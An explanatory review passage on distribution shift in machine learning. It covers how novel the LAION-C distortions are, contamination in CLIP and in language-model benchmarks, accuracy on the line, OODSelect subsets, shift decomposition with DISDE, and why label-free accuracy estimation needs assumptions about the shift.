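The undistorted originals are ImageNet validation photographs, 273 for each of 16 broad categories such as bird, boat and bottle. Applying six distortions to each photograph at five strengths gives just over 131,000 test images. Li and colleagues ran 58 vision models on them, from small networks trained only on ImageNet to large ones pretrained on web data.

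They also tested 19 students in a dark laboratory. In each trial, a student saw an image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of the 16 categories. The experiment produced 11,400 trials, an average of 600 per student.

The best models matched or beat the best people. The best model was far ahead of the best participant on Stickers, Geometric Shapes and Luminance Checkerboard. Results were closer on the other three distortions, and people beat every model on Vertical Lines at full strength. Comparing the best of 58 models with the best of 19 people somewhat favours the models, and participants still did better than most models on Mosaic and Glitched. Even so, this is a large change from the earlier studies that Li and colleagues cite, in which people were far ahead only a few years before.

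Models and people also tended to get different images wrong. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of images, and κ is 0. κ for pairs of one person and one model was between 0 and about 0.4. At 80% accuracy, a κ of 0.4 means agreement on about 81% of images. Li and colleagues infer that the models succeed by using different cues than people do, probably including the background.

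### How strong is the evidence that the distortions are new?

The search of LAION is good evidence that ImageNet-C's corruptions are not new. It is much weaker evidence that LAION-C's distortions are new, because photo mosaics and glitch art are popular on the web and some examples are probably in the collection. Li and colleagues say at one point that models have not encountered these distortions in training. The search cannot establish that, and their selection rule required only that each distortion be unlikely to occur in web-scale collections.

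They also compared the collections numerically with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A network converts each image into a list of numbers, called features. The FID then compares the mean m and covariance matrix C of the features in two collections:

FID = |m₁ − m₂|² + tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. This supports the claim that LAION-C is less like LAION as a whole. But the FID compares whole collections, so it mostly bears on the weak meaning of OOD. A set of blurred photographs can be far from LAION even if LAION contains millions of blurred photographs, and no particular distance marks the point where a distortion becomes new. The features also came from a CLIP-trained network, and it is unclear how well such a network represents distortions it has rarely seen.

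Difficulty is the least convincing of the three kinds of evidence. Models average around 60% accuracy or more on ImageNet-C and much less on LAION-C, and Li and colleagues reason that the harder test is probably more OOD. But test data can be hard without being new, as images of densely growing wheat in WILDS are. Li and colleagues also picked distortions that gave models trouble in early trials, and they set the top strength so that either people or a standard network could only guess. The low accuracy on LAION-C is therefore partly a result of its design, which makes it poor evidence of novelty.

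Using low accuracy to show that data are OOD can become circular, because it makes the claim that "models do badly on OOD data" true by definition. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, is a clear example. For closed models, whose training data outsiders cannot inspect, its evidence that the test data are OOD is the drop in the models' performance.

The extra-training experiment in the table gives better evidence, although Li and colleagues ran it to check that the distorted photographs still contained enough information to classify. They further trained a large model that had already learned from two billion web images, using 336,000 distorted photographs from ImageNet's training set. Its average accuracy over the six distortions rose from 57% to 88%. On undistorted photographs, its accuracy stayed above 99%, so the model had not simply become better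 at the 16 categories.

Because only the training data changed between the two measurements, much of the original difficulty seems to have come from unfamiliarity. Koh and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to separate shift from difficulty. The gain was 43 points for Stickers but only 10 for Luminance Checkerboard, which the model already handled well. Repeating the experiment on ImageNet-C would test whether the gain there is smaller, as it should be if web images already contain its corruptions.

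Another objection is that ordinary cameras don't produce photographs with the Vertical Lines distortion, so accuracy on LAION-C does not estimate the error probability in any real setting. Li and colleagues accept this because they think anything realistic is already in the training data. They offer the benchmark as a stand-in for unexpected inputs in general, and they chose distortions that test useful abilities, such as recognising a partly hidden object or handling uneven light.

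That is a reasonable motive, but it assumes that success on one strange input predicts success on another. The model in the table scored from 25% to 88% before its extra training, depending on the distortion, so its results on these six may be poor predictors of its score on a seventh. The benchmark is also public and could end up in training data. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on it except for analysis.

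### The dispute over CLIP

The concern about web data began with CLIP's results on sketches, paintings and other renditions of objects. CLIP classifies an image by choosing the caption that fits it best from a list such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". It did far better on renditions than models trained on ImageNet. Either it had learned to generalise from photographs to drawings, or its web training data included many drawings.

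Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) tested whether close matches to the test images explained the difference. They started with a version of LAION without duplicates, about 200 million images, and added ImageNet's training set. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then removed every web image that was more similar to the sketch than that one. After this pruning, the test sketches were as far from the web collection as from ImageNet.

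Pruning the close matches removed 8.3 million images. A CLIP model trained on the rest got 44.8% of ImageNet-Sketch right, compared with 50.2% without pruning. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to get about 14%. Close matches therefore explained only about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point lead. The researchers concluded that something else about the web data, perhaps its scale and diversity, had led CLIP to learn more general features.

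A year later, several of the same researchers challenged that conclusion. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sample contamination, where the training data contain near-copies of test images, from domain contamination, where they contain other images in the same style. The earlier study's pruning had dealt with only sample contamination. One of its pruned collections excluded close matches to six test sets, but at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions.

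To remove the style itself, they labelled 19,000 random web images by hand and used most of them to train classifiers that separate natural images from renditions. With these classifiers, they collected 57 million images, almost all of them natural. They trained one CLIP model on this set and others on equally large mixtures of natural images and renditions, then tested all the models on cleaned test sets.

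| Training images (57 million in each case) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images rose slightly. The two studies' measurements are compatible because near-copies of the test images contributed little to accuracy on renditions, while other images in the same style contributed a lot. But the 2024 result undermines the earlier inference that CLIP had generalised across styles.

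The result still depends on how each style is defined. For this reason, the 2023 study made no claim about "true" OOD performance, citing tattoos and small sketches on objects in photographs as images that may or may not belong to the sketch domain. The 2024 study classified images by texture, counting those with fine detail as natural and those with flat or simplified surfaces as renditions. At the strict setting used to build the training sets, 64% of the web images fell into neither group.

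Removing renditions also makes training data less varied, which might itself lower accuracy even if the model doesn't need to have seen the test style. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, separated the effect of variety from that of seeing the test style by training CLIP on controlled data mixtures of similar size. A model trained almost entirely on natural images had 19.5% accuracy on sketches. Adding paintings, clip art and other styles, but no sketches, raised this to 30.1%. When the training data also included sketches of the tested objects, accuracy was 44.3%. Variety therefore improved generalisation to an unseen style, but more of the total gain came from seeing that style. Variety did not help when the unseen style was very crude doodles.

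Training on sketches of some objects can slightly reduce a model's accuracy on sketches of others. When the varied training data included sketches of some of the possible answers but not of the tested objects, accuracy was 28.1%, compared with 30.1% without any sketches. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to classify every sketch as one of the objects sketched in its training data. Replacing those sketches with drawings of objects that were not possible answers raised accuracy to 36.9%, which supports their explanation. The familiarity of a test image is therefore a matter of degree, even when researchers control all the training data.

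### Language models with secret training data

LAION is public, so researchers could search it, filter it and train new models on what was left. The developers of leading language models mostly keep their training data secret, but public text collections give some idea of the likely overlap with test data. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) used exact text search and found that 27.7% of the entries in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, were contaminated in one such collection.

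Sometimes a model's output is enough to show that it was trained on a test. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model the company checked could reproduce the reference solution or details of the problem text for some tasks in that coding test. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), one model, after answering a test question, wrote out other questions from the same test with their answers. It reproduced 80% of GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, in this way. Exact reproduction is strong evidence that a model was trained on the test, but a model may also have been trained on questions it does not reproduce.

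Another approach is to compare old questions with new ones. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on mathematics competitions soon after they take place. It compares scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, an American school competition, using human contestants' results to adjust for difficulty. Many models did better on the 2024 problems than expected from the human results, often by 10–20%, probably because they had seen those problems in training. But recent questions are not always new. Eight of the 30 problems from 2025 were already online in similar form.

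In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered old questions instead. A language model turned each question into a template, along with one program that picks new values and another that calculates the answer. For example, "Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob" becomes "Alice has n apples and gives k to Bob", with the answer n − k. The researchers used the answer program on new questions only after it gave the right answer to the original. They then compared 16 models on the original and altered questions.

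| Test | Original questions | Altered questions | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (easy, widely circulated) | 94.9% | 95.2% | +0.4 |
| Beyond-AIME (hard, less circulated) | 58.3% | 57.3% | −1.0 |
| AIME 2025 (hard, widely circulated) | 79.2% | 72.1% | −7.1 |
| AIME 2024 (hard, in circulation longer) | 84.5% | 70.3% | −14.2 |

All 16 models did worse on the altered AIME questions from both years. Cheng and colleagues attribute the drop to the models' familiarity with the originals. If rewriting simply made hard questions harder, Beyond-AIME should have shown a similar drop, but it did not. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) also found that simple alterations to test problems had little effect on most models' accuracy. The AIME 2025 problems, which MathArena used as its new test, may themselves have become familiar to later models.

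The size of the effect is less certain than the table suggests. The 95% confidence interval for the AIME 2024 drop, 11.4 to 17.0 points, reflects variation among the 16 models but not the choice of just 30 problems. Some of the new versions may also be harder. In one example, a model used a step that works for the square grid in the original problem but not for the grid in the new version. The model may have partly remembered the original solution, or it may have made an ordinary mistake on a less convenient grid. Cheng and colleagues say confirming contamination would require the training data.

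The lack of a drop is also hard to interpret. Scores on GSM8K may have stayed level because these models can solve easy problems whether or not they have seen them. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, showed that the wording of questions can also hide exposure. They had a language model write 1,643 multi-step questions from mathematics and physics papers, then tested eight models on the questions. On average, accuracy was about 2 points higher on questions from papers that appeared after a model's training cutoff, the date its training data end. On fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of some of the same papers, three of these models did 0.7 to 2.3 points worse for papers from after the cutoff.

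In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested a model whose training data are public, using questions based on 40 papers known to be in those data. They estimated which of a sample of 10,000 training documents had most influenced the model's answer to each question. The source paper ranked as the most influential for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the questions written by a language model. Without access to the training data, "out-of-distribution" can therefore mean only that a question is newer than the model or differs from known questions in some specified way, not that the model has never seen anything similar.

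## Whether accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy under shift

Shifted test data are expensive to collect and label, so developers mostly compare models on data similar to the training data. This works if the models that do best on familiar data also do best under shift. The ranking of models hardly changed on ImageNetV2, and researchers then found the same pattern in other datasets often enough that some advised developers to prioritize accuracy on familiar data. Others have disputed that advice since 2023.

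### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models. Within each experiment, the models shared a training distribution but differed in design, settings, length of training and amount of data. They plotted each model's out-of-distribution accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy. On most of the shifts they tested, the points fell close to a straight line once both axes had a suitable scale.

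The scale matters because accuracy stops at 100%, so a straight line through raw accuracies would eventually run off the chart. The probit transform removes the limit. It replaces an accuracy with Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Accuracy on the line means that, for some constants a and b, nearly all models satisfy

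Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b.

Suppose every model's accuracy falls by 0.5 on the probit scale under distribution shift. Models with in-distribution accuracies of 50%, 84.1% and 97.7% then have out-of-distribution accuracies of 30.9%, 69.1% and 93.3%, which are drops of 19.1, 15.0 and 4.4 percentage points.

The table gives some of the results. R² is the share of the variation in rescaled OOD accuracy that the line accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit.

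| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a re-collected test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from WILDS | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Camera-trap photos from WILDS, after pretraining on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
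| Camera-trap photos from WILDS only | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, even older methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as neural networks when accuracy under shift was plotted against in-distribution (ID) accuracy. Training for longer or on more data moved models along the line but not off it. Existing theory had not predicted such a regular pattern. It only limited the gap between a model's two accuracies to some measure of the distance between the distributions, so models with equal ID accuracy could still perform very differently under shift.

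The tumour slides in WILDS were the clearest exception. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored from about 50% (chance level) to 95% on slides from a new hospital. The spread remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs. CIFAR-10 images with added random noise were another exception.

### Effective robustness

A line fitted to the accuracies of ordinary models can also be used to judge unusual ones. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) had already used such a line in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* to separate robustness from accuracy. Unless the two are separated, an inaccurate model can look robust, as happened with TableShift and ControlledShifts.

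Taori and colleagues compare each model with ordinary models that have the same ID accuracy. If β(x) is the OOD accuracy that the line predicts for an ID accuracy of x, then

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy).

On the example line above, a model with 84.1% ID accuracy should get 69.1% under shift. If it gets 73%, its effective robustness is 3.9 percentage points, its height above the line. CLIP's 36-point lead on sketches, described in the previous section, is effective robustness.

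A technique can raise a model's effective robustness while lowering its OOD accuracy. In the study, networks trained to withstand tiny, deliberate changes to their inputs averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on a test that counts the worst result among neighbouring video frames. But the ResNet-50 networks among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than an ordinary ResNet-50. Their ID accuracy had fallen so far that even their poor OOD accuracy was above the line. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that a technique causes in a given model.

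"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" (Taori et al., 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. It used 78 standard models to fit a line predicting accuracy under shift from accuracy on the original test set, after a logit transform of both. A model's effective robustness is how far its accuracy under shift exceeds that prediction. Most robustness techniques gave no benefit on natural shifts, meaning test sets of unmodified images, even when they helped against artificial noise or blur. Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception, and the gains were small. On new test sets, the best models trained this way had effective robustness of 1 to 2 percentage points, and one network trained on 300 million images was slightly below the line.

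Selecting test images by difficulty can also make the relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy under shift nonlinear. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet photographs scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while among better models, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose steeply with accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

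### What the line seemed to show about spurious correlations

Suppose most training photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand. A model can then use the background to tell the animals apart. The correlation between background and animal is spurious, because it helps on the training data but fails for a cow on a beach. If the new test set contains many such cows, models that rely heavily on the background should do well on familiar photographs and badly on new ones. On a plot of each model's accuracy on new photographs against its accuracy on familiar ones, the points would slope downwards.

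Early studies almost never found that out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy fell as in-distribution (ID) accuracy rose. In a large 2022 study, Wenzel and colleagues reported no trade-off in which more accurate models overfitted to spurious features. They advised practitioners who want robustness to focus on reducing ID error. Miller and colleagues more cautiously wrote that improving ID performance reliably improved OOD performance, but they left open whether it was the best way to do so.

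Teney, Lin and colleagues argued in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023) that the models in earlier studies were too similar. Different network designs often learn similar solutions, so testing many designs may still cover only a small part of the range of possible solutions.

They returned to the tumour slides with ten networks that the dataset's creators had trained from different random starting points. They retrained only the last layer of each network, using ten random seeds and between one and ten passes over the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. A second method, which trains 24 classifiers at once and penalises them for responding to the same features, gave 24,000 more.

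Within nearly every group of classifiers built on the same network, longer training raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy. The effect was small among the ordinary classifiers, and sometimes visible only on an enlarged plot. It was obvious among the deliberately varied classifiers, which covered a wider range. Their OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then fell. When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes and pooled all ten networks, the slope disappeared, and the points formed the same vertical strip that Wenzel and colleagues had reported.

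Inverse patterns also appeared in four of five other datasets. One contains abstracts of scientific papers, with training and test papers from different periods. Another, Waterbirds, is an artificial dataset whose test data reverse the usual link between a bird and its background.

If accuracy under shift peaks before ID accuracy does, choosing the model with the highest ID accuracy discards the one that would have done best under shift. The main DomainBed comparison has this weakness because it selected each method's settings by accuracy on the training domains. Its Colored MNIST results show how much the selection criterion can matter.

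The experiments are better evidence that inverse patterns exist than that they are common. Waterbirds reverses a correlation by design, and the experiments trained classifiers to be as different as possible, which few developers would do. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that the frequency of inverse patterns is difficult to estimate. The trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy may also be avoidable. On the tumour slides, methods that build in knowledge of the task have beaten both the best ID and the best OOD accuracy in Teney and colleagues' experiments.

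Accuracy under shift can fall as accuracy on familiar data rises, even without spurious correlations. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data combined with nuisance features, which carry no useful information about the answer, can be enough to cause this.

### When the relation between inputs and answers changes

All the shifts in Miller and colleagues' study involved images, where the correct label for a given picture rarely changes. In tabular data, however, Liu, Wang and colleagues found that about 80% of 169 pairs of source and target populations differed mainly by a Y|X-shift, and that the linear relationship between ID accuracy and accuracy under shift breaks down in such cases. This is probably because a model with high ID accuracy has closely learned the old relation between inputs and answers, which may not help once that relation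 has changed.

To label a shift as "mainly Y|X", researchers need a way to divide a drop in accuracy between the two types of shift. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) provides one, called DISDE (distribution shift decomposition). In the paper's main example, a model trained on data from West Virginia to predict whether people have a job was right for 70% of people there, but only 61% in Maryland.

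Because a comparison of P(Y|X) makes sense only for inputs that occur in both states, DISDE introduces a shared mix of inputs, S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of an input in the old and new populations, its weight in S is proportional to

p(x) · q(x) ÷ [p(x) + q(x)].

Here is an example with invented groups and rates that reproduce the real totals.

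| Group | Share in West Virginia | Share in Maryland | Share in S | Error in West Virginia | Error in Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 25% | 60% | 25% | 30% |
| B | 25% | 25% | 40% | 45% | 50% |
| C | 0% | 50% | 0% | – | 38% |

DISDE goes from one state to the other in three steps:

- Keep the West Virginia error rates but change the mix of people to S. The error rises from 30% to 33%, because S contains more of the difficult group B. This is X-shift.
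- Keep the mix at S but switch to the Maryland error rates. The error rises from 33% to 38%. This is Y|X-shift.
- Keep the Maryland error rates but change the mix to Maryland's. The error rises from 38% to 39%, because half of Maryland's people belong to group C. This is X-shift again.

The nine-point increase therefore consists of four points of X-shift and five of Y|X-shift. Real records have too many columns to list the groups, so Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to estimate the probability that a record comes from the new population. With equal numbers of records from both populations, this probability is q(x) ÷ [p(x) + q(x)]. To match S, each old record is weighted by this probability and each new record by one minus it.

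The type of shift can guide repairs. If difficult but familiar cases have become more common, reweighting the old training data may be enough. If the new inputs were rare or absent in training, the model needs more examples of them. If the relation between inputs and labels has changed substantially (a large Y|X shift), the repair may require new labels from the target population or an extra variable that makes the relation stable again.

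S can reasonably be defined in several ways, but Cai and colleagues found that the choice had little effect on their broad conclusions. DISDE also cannot detect a changed relation between X and Y for people like group C, because the old population contains none of them. Recording another column can turn a Y|X-shift into an X-shift, so the 80% figure describes these tables only with their current columns. Even so, the figure is a good reason not to assume that the line found for images will hold for hospital or bank records.

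### Benchmarks that cannot test for shortcuts

Even where accuracy on shifted data rises linearly with accuracy on familiar data, a pattern called accuracy on the line, this may reflect the benchmark more than the models. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that a benchmark can test reliance on spurious correlations only if that reliance lowers accuracy on its shifted data. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for this and show that accuracy on the line disappears when the conditions hold. They therefore call benchmarks that show the pattern misspecified for testing reliance on spurious correlations.

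Three of the same researchers had stated the condition in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024). Under shift, the non-causal correlation must either reverse or become weak enough compared with the noise.

In the cows and camels example, a small shift may not change which of two models is more accurate. One model could use only the background and be right whenever the background is the usual one, while another uses only the animal's shape and is right 85% of the time everywhere. If 95% of the training photographs have the usual background, the background model is more accurate on familiar data, 95% to 85%. It is still more accurate on a shifted test set where 90% have the usual background, 90% to 85%, so a plot of shifted accuracy against familiar accuracy slopes upward. The shape model becomes more accurate only when the share drops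 below 85%. At 50%, the background carries no information about the animal, and the background model is 35 points less accurate.

Salaudeen and colleagues examined leading OOD datasets and found that most show accuracy on the line. This gives another explanation for DomainBed's finding that specialised methods rarely beat ordinary training. Many of those methods try to make a model ignore unstable correlations. If the correlations remain useful in the test domain, ignoring them doesn't help and may reduce accuracy.

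*Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes a dataset of lung images used to detect collapsed lungs. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relied on the tube could score well on test images with the same pattern but miss patients who had not yet been treated, who most need a diagnosis.

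For testing whether models fail when correlations in the data change, Salaudeen and colleagues prefer benchmarks where accuracy on familiar data does not reliably predict accuracy under shift. They suggest looking for data in which an outside event, such as a pandemic, disrupted the usual correlations.

Their argument is convincing for that purpose, but "misspecified" could mislead if taken more broadly. If a camera-trap benchmark shows the line and a biologist's new cameras differ from the old ones in the same way, ID accuracy is a useful guide for that biologist. Noisy data can also break the line, so its absence doesn't prove that a benchmark tests for shortcuts. And benchmarks selected for lacking the line would be poor evidence of how often shortcuts cause harm, because of a selection effect like the one in WILDS.

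### OODSelect: looking inside the average

Accuracy under shift can also rise with accuracy on familiar data across a whole test set but fall on part of it. Suppose one model is more accurate than another on familiar data, and gets 88 of 100 shifted test images right while the weaker model gets 80. On 30 of those images, the stronger model gets 28 right and the weaker one 18, but on the other 70, the stronger model gets 60 right and the weaker one 62.

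Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, built OODSelect, a method that searches existing benchmarks for subsets of out-of-distribution (OOD) examples on which models with higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy do worse. For each dataset, they trained between 710 and 4,200 models on the same ID data, recorded which OOD examples each model got right, and used those records to search for a subset of a chosen size, N.

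There are far too many subsets to try them all. OODSelect instead gives every example a weight between 0 and 1 and gradually adjusts the weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

correlation(ID accuracy, weighted OOD accuracy) + λ · (N − sum of weights)².

Both accuracies are on the probit scale. The correlation ranges from −1 (a perfect downward line) to 1 (a perfect upward line). The last term keeps the total weight close to N, and λ controls how strictly it does so. The search used 60% of the models, its settings were chosen using another 20%, and the reported correlations come from the remaining 20%.

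One of the datasets, Terra Incognita, contains camera-trap photographs of wild animals. The models were trained on photographs from three locations and tested on 6,122 from a fourth. Across all the test photographs, the correlation between accuracy at the familiar locations and accuracy at the new one was 0.89. On 1,000 selected test photographs, it was −0.77. In the examples Salaudeen and colleagues show, the selected bobcats are partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the excluded ones stand in the centre of the frame in daylight.

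The chest X-ray result is more striking because the subset contains most of the test images. The models were trained on four collections and then tested on detecting any abnormality in X-rays from another hospital system. The correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on the new X-rays was 0.86 over all 71,433 test images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. The study's appendix gives a weaker correlation of −0.46 for a subset of that size, and −0.83 for one of 50,000.

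A correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, not how steep the line is. In the invented example above, the strong model was only two images worse on the larger part. So a negative correlation on 55,000 X-rays doesn't mean that better models fail on most of those images. A smaller subset may account for most of the effect.

### Could an optimiser always find a bad subset?

With only two models, it is trivial to find a subset of images where the stronger one does worse, by picking images that only the weaker one got right. A search over thousands of images might do something similar on a larger scale, so such a subset is weak evidence by itself. Salaudeen and colleagues' controls address this objection.

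For each dataset, the table shows the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation, which they define as about −0.3 or lower. All figures come from the appendix. The random and hardest subsets are the same size as the selected one, and the hardest subset contains the examples that the largest number of models got wrong. The last column gives the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less.

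| Dataset | All test data | Size of subset | Selected | Random | Hardest | Selected, by rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 | −0.32 |
| Toxic comments | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | −0.73 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| VLCS (everyday photographs) | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | 0.94 | −0.23 | −0.43 |
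| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | 0.99 | 0.92 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | 0.90 | −0.22 | −0.54 |
| PACS (sketches) | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.35 |

The most important control is testing on held-out models. The negative correlation persisted in these models, though it should have disappeared if the search had merely exploited accidental errors of the models it used. Models with high ID accuracy therefore share some systematic errors. Similar designs might share errors for trivial reasons, so the researchers also put whole families of networks entirely on one side of the split. In the chest X-ray test, the negative correlation weakened but remained.

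Random subsets kept almost the same correlation as the full data, which rules out small size as the cause. But this comparison does not answer the objection, because nobody expects a random subset to match the result of a deliberate search.

The comparison with the hardest examples is more useful, though its results are clearer for some datasets than others. The correlation was 0.26 for the 30,000 hardest chest X-rays and −0.99 for the 30,000 that the search selected, so the search had clearly found something other than difficulty. In VLCS, the correlations of −0.33 and −0.23 are too close to distinguish, given standard errors of nearly 0.2. For very small subsets, the correlation on the hardest examples is often exactly zero, probably because every model got all of them wrong, which leaves no differences to correlate.

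PACS gives the best direct evidence that OODSelect can fail to find a large subset on which accuracy on familiar data and accuracy under shift are negatively correlated. With 2,804 models and 3,929 sketches, it found a subset of only 250 sketches with a correlation of −0.30, and the correlation rose to zero by 750 sketches. If an optimiser could always find a large subset with a negative correlation, it should have found one here.

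Some of the results are weaker when measured by rank correlation. Salaudeen and colleagues say that using ranks does not change their conclusions, but the correlation becomes positive for PACS and one of the hospitals. On the 1,000 Terra Incognita photographs, it shrinks from −0.77 to −0.22, and a few extreme models seem to account for much of the larger figure. The chest X-ray and toxic-comment results weaken much less.

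The controls show that several benchmarks contain large subsets with systematic reversals, but not that spurious correlations cause the reversals. Incorrect labels could have a similar effect, because a better model is more likely to give the true answer, which would then be marked wrong. Label errors could hardly account for most of 55,000 X-rays, but they might account for part of the core that drives the correlation.

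Another experiment offers some evidence against this explanation. Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models, which can classify images without training on the dataset, and found positive correlations on the selected subsets, from 0.62 for VLCS to 1.00 for the tumour slides. If most of the labels behind the reversal were wrong, the better vision-language models should also have done worse on these subsets. The reversal therefore seems to depend on what the other models learned from the ID training data. But the vision-language models may have seen these public datasets in training, and Salaudeen and colleagues warn against taking the result as a sign of robustness.

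It is also hard to say what the selected images have in common. In the chest X-rays, one category of conditions affecting the lining of the lung appeared in 68% of the selected images and 61% of all images. The selected images also differed in patients' sex and race and in the presence of medical support devices. These differences are statistically significant but don't identify the pattern that misled the models. Automatic descriptions of the photographs in other datasets were inconsistent. Salaudeen and colleagues write in the preprint's abstract that the positive correlation in benchmarks is "often" an artifact of averaging, and in the conference abstract that it "can be" one. The evidence better supports the second, weaker claim.

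They recommend using the large subsets as standalone test sets. However, the search chose examples that favour models with low ID accuracy, so a new training method could raise its subset score simply by making the model worse at the original task. The score is therefore informative only alongside accuracy on the ID data and on the full OOD set.

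## Estimating accuracy on new data without labels

All the results so far come from labelled test data from shifted distributions. Developers often have no labels for the new data when a model goes into use. A hospital may have thousands of new scans but no confirmed diagnoses, and a radar operator may never learn whether a faint echo came from a ship. Developers do have a trained model, labelled data from the old, or source, distribution, and unlabelled inputs from the new, or target, distribution. They want to know the model's error probability on the target distribution.

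Accuracy on the line can't by itself estimate accuracy without labels, because fitting the line requires the accuracies of several models under shift, and measuring those requires target labels.

### Why unlabelled data are not enough

Suppose a clinic's model predicts influenza for exactly the patients who cough. As in the earlier example, 90% of influenza patients cough and 10% of other patients do. When the developer tests the model, 10% of patients have influenza, so 18% cough. The model is wrong about 10% of all patients, made up of the 9% who cough without having influenza and the 1% who have influenza without coughing.

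A month later, half of the patients cough, and nobody has diagnosed them yet. At least three explanations fit.

| What happened | Cough without influenza | Influenza without a cough | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| An influenza epidemic, with the usual symptoms (label shift) | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| More coughing patients, each as likely to have influenza as before (covariate shift) | 25% | 0.6% | 25.6% |
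| Smoke that makes healthy people cough (concept shift) | 41% | 1% | 42% |

The unlabelled data are identical in all three cases, so any method that uses only the old labelled data and the new inputs gives the same estimate each time. That estimate can be right in at most one case. Recording more patients would not help, because the share who cough would still be 50%.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that even complete knowledge of the source distribution and the target inputs does not determine an arbitrary classifier's target error, unless an assumption about the shift also determines P(Y|X) on the target. Knowing P(Y|X) is enough to construct the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding that classifier. Every method below therefore depends on an assumption about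 the shift, stated or not.

### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, the old errors are still informative and only need new weights. Let p(x) and q(x) be the frequencies of an input x in the source and target data, and let e(x) be the probability that the model is wrong on x. Covariate shift leaves P(Y|X) alone, so e(x) is the same in both places, and

target error = Σ q(x) · e(x) = Σ p(x) · [q(x) ÷ p(x)] · e(x).

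The last expression is an average over source data in which each example has the weight q(x) ÷ p(x).

For the road-sign classifier, 5% of the source photographs and 50% of the coastal ones show fog. A clear photograph gets a weight of 0.50 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.53, and a foggy one gets 0.50 ÷ 0.05 = 10. The 19 errors on clear photographs and the 10 on foggy ones then count as 19 × 0.53 + 10 × 10, or about 110 errors in 1,000, which is the same 11% as before.

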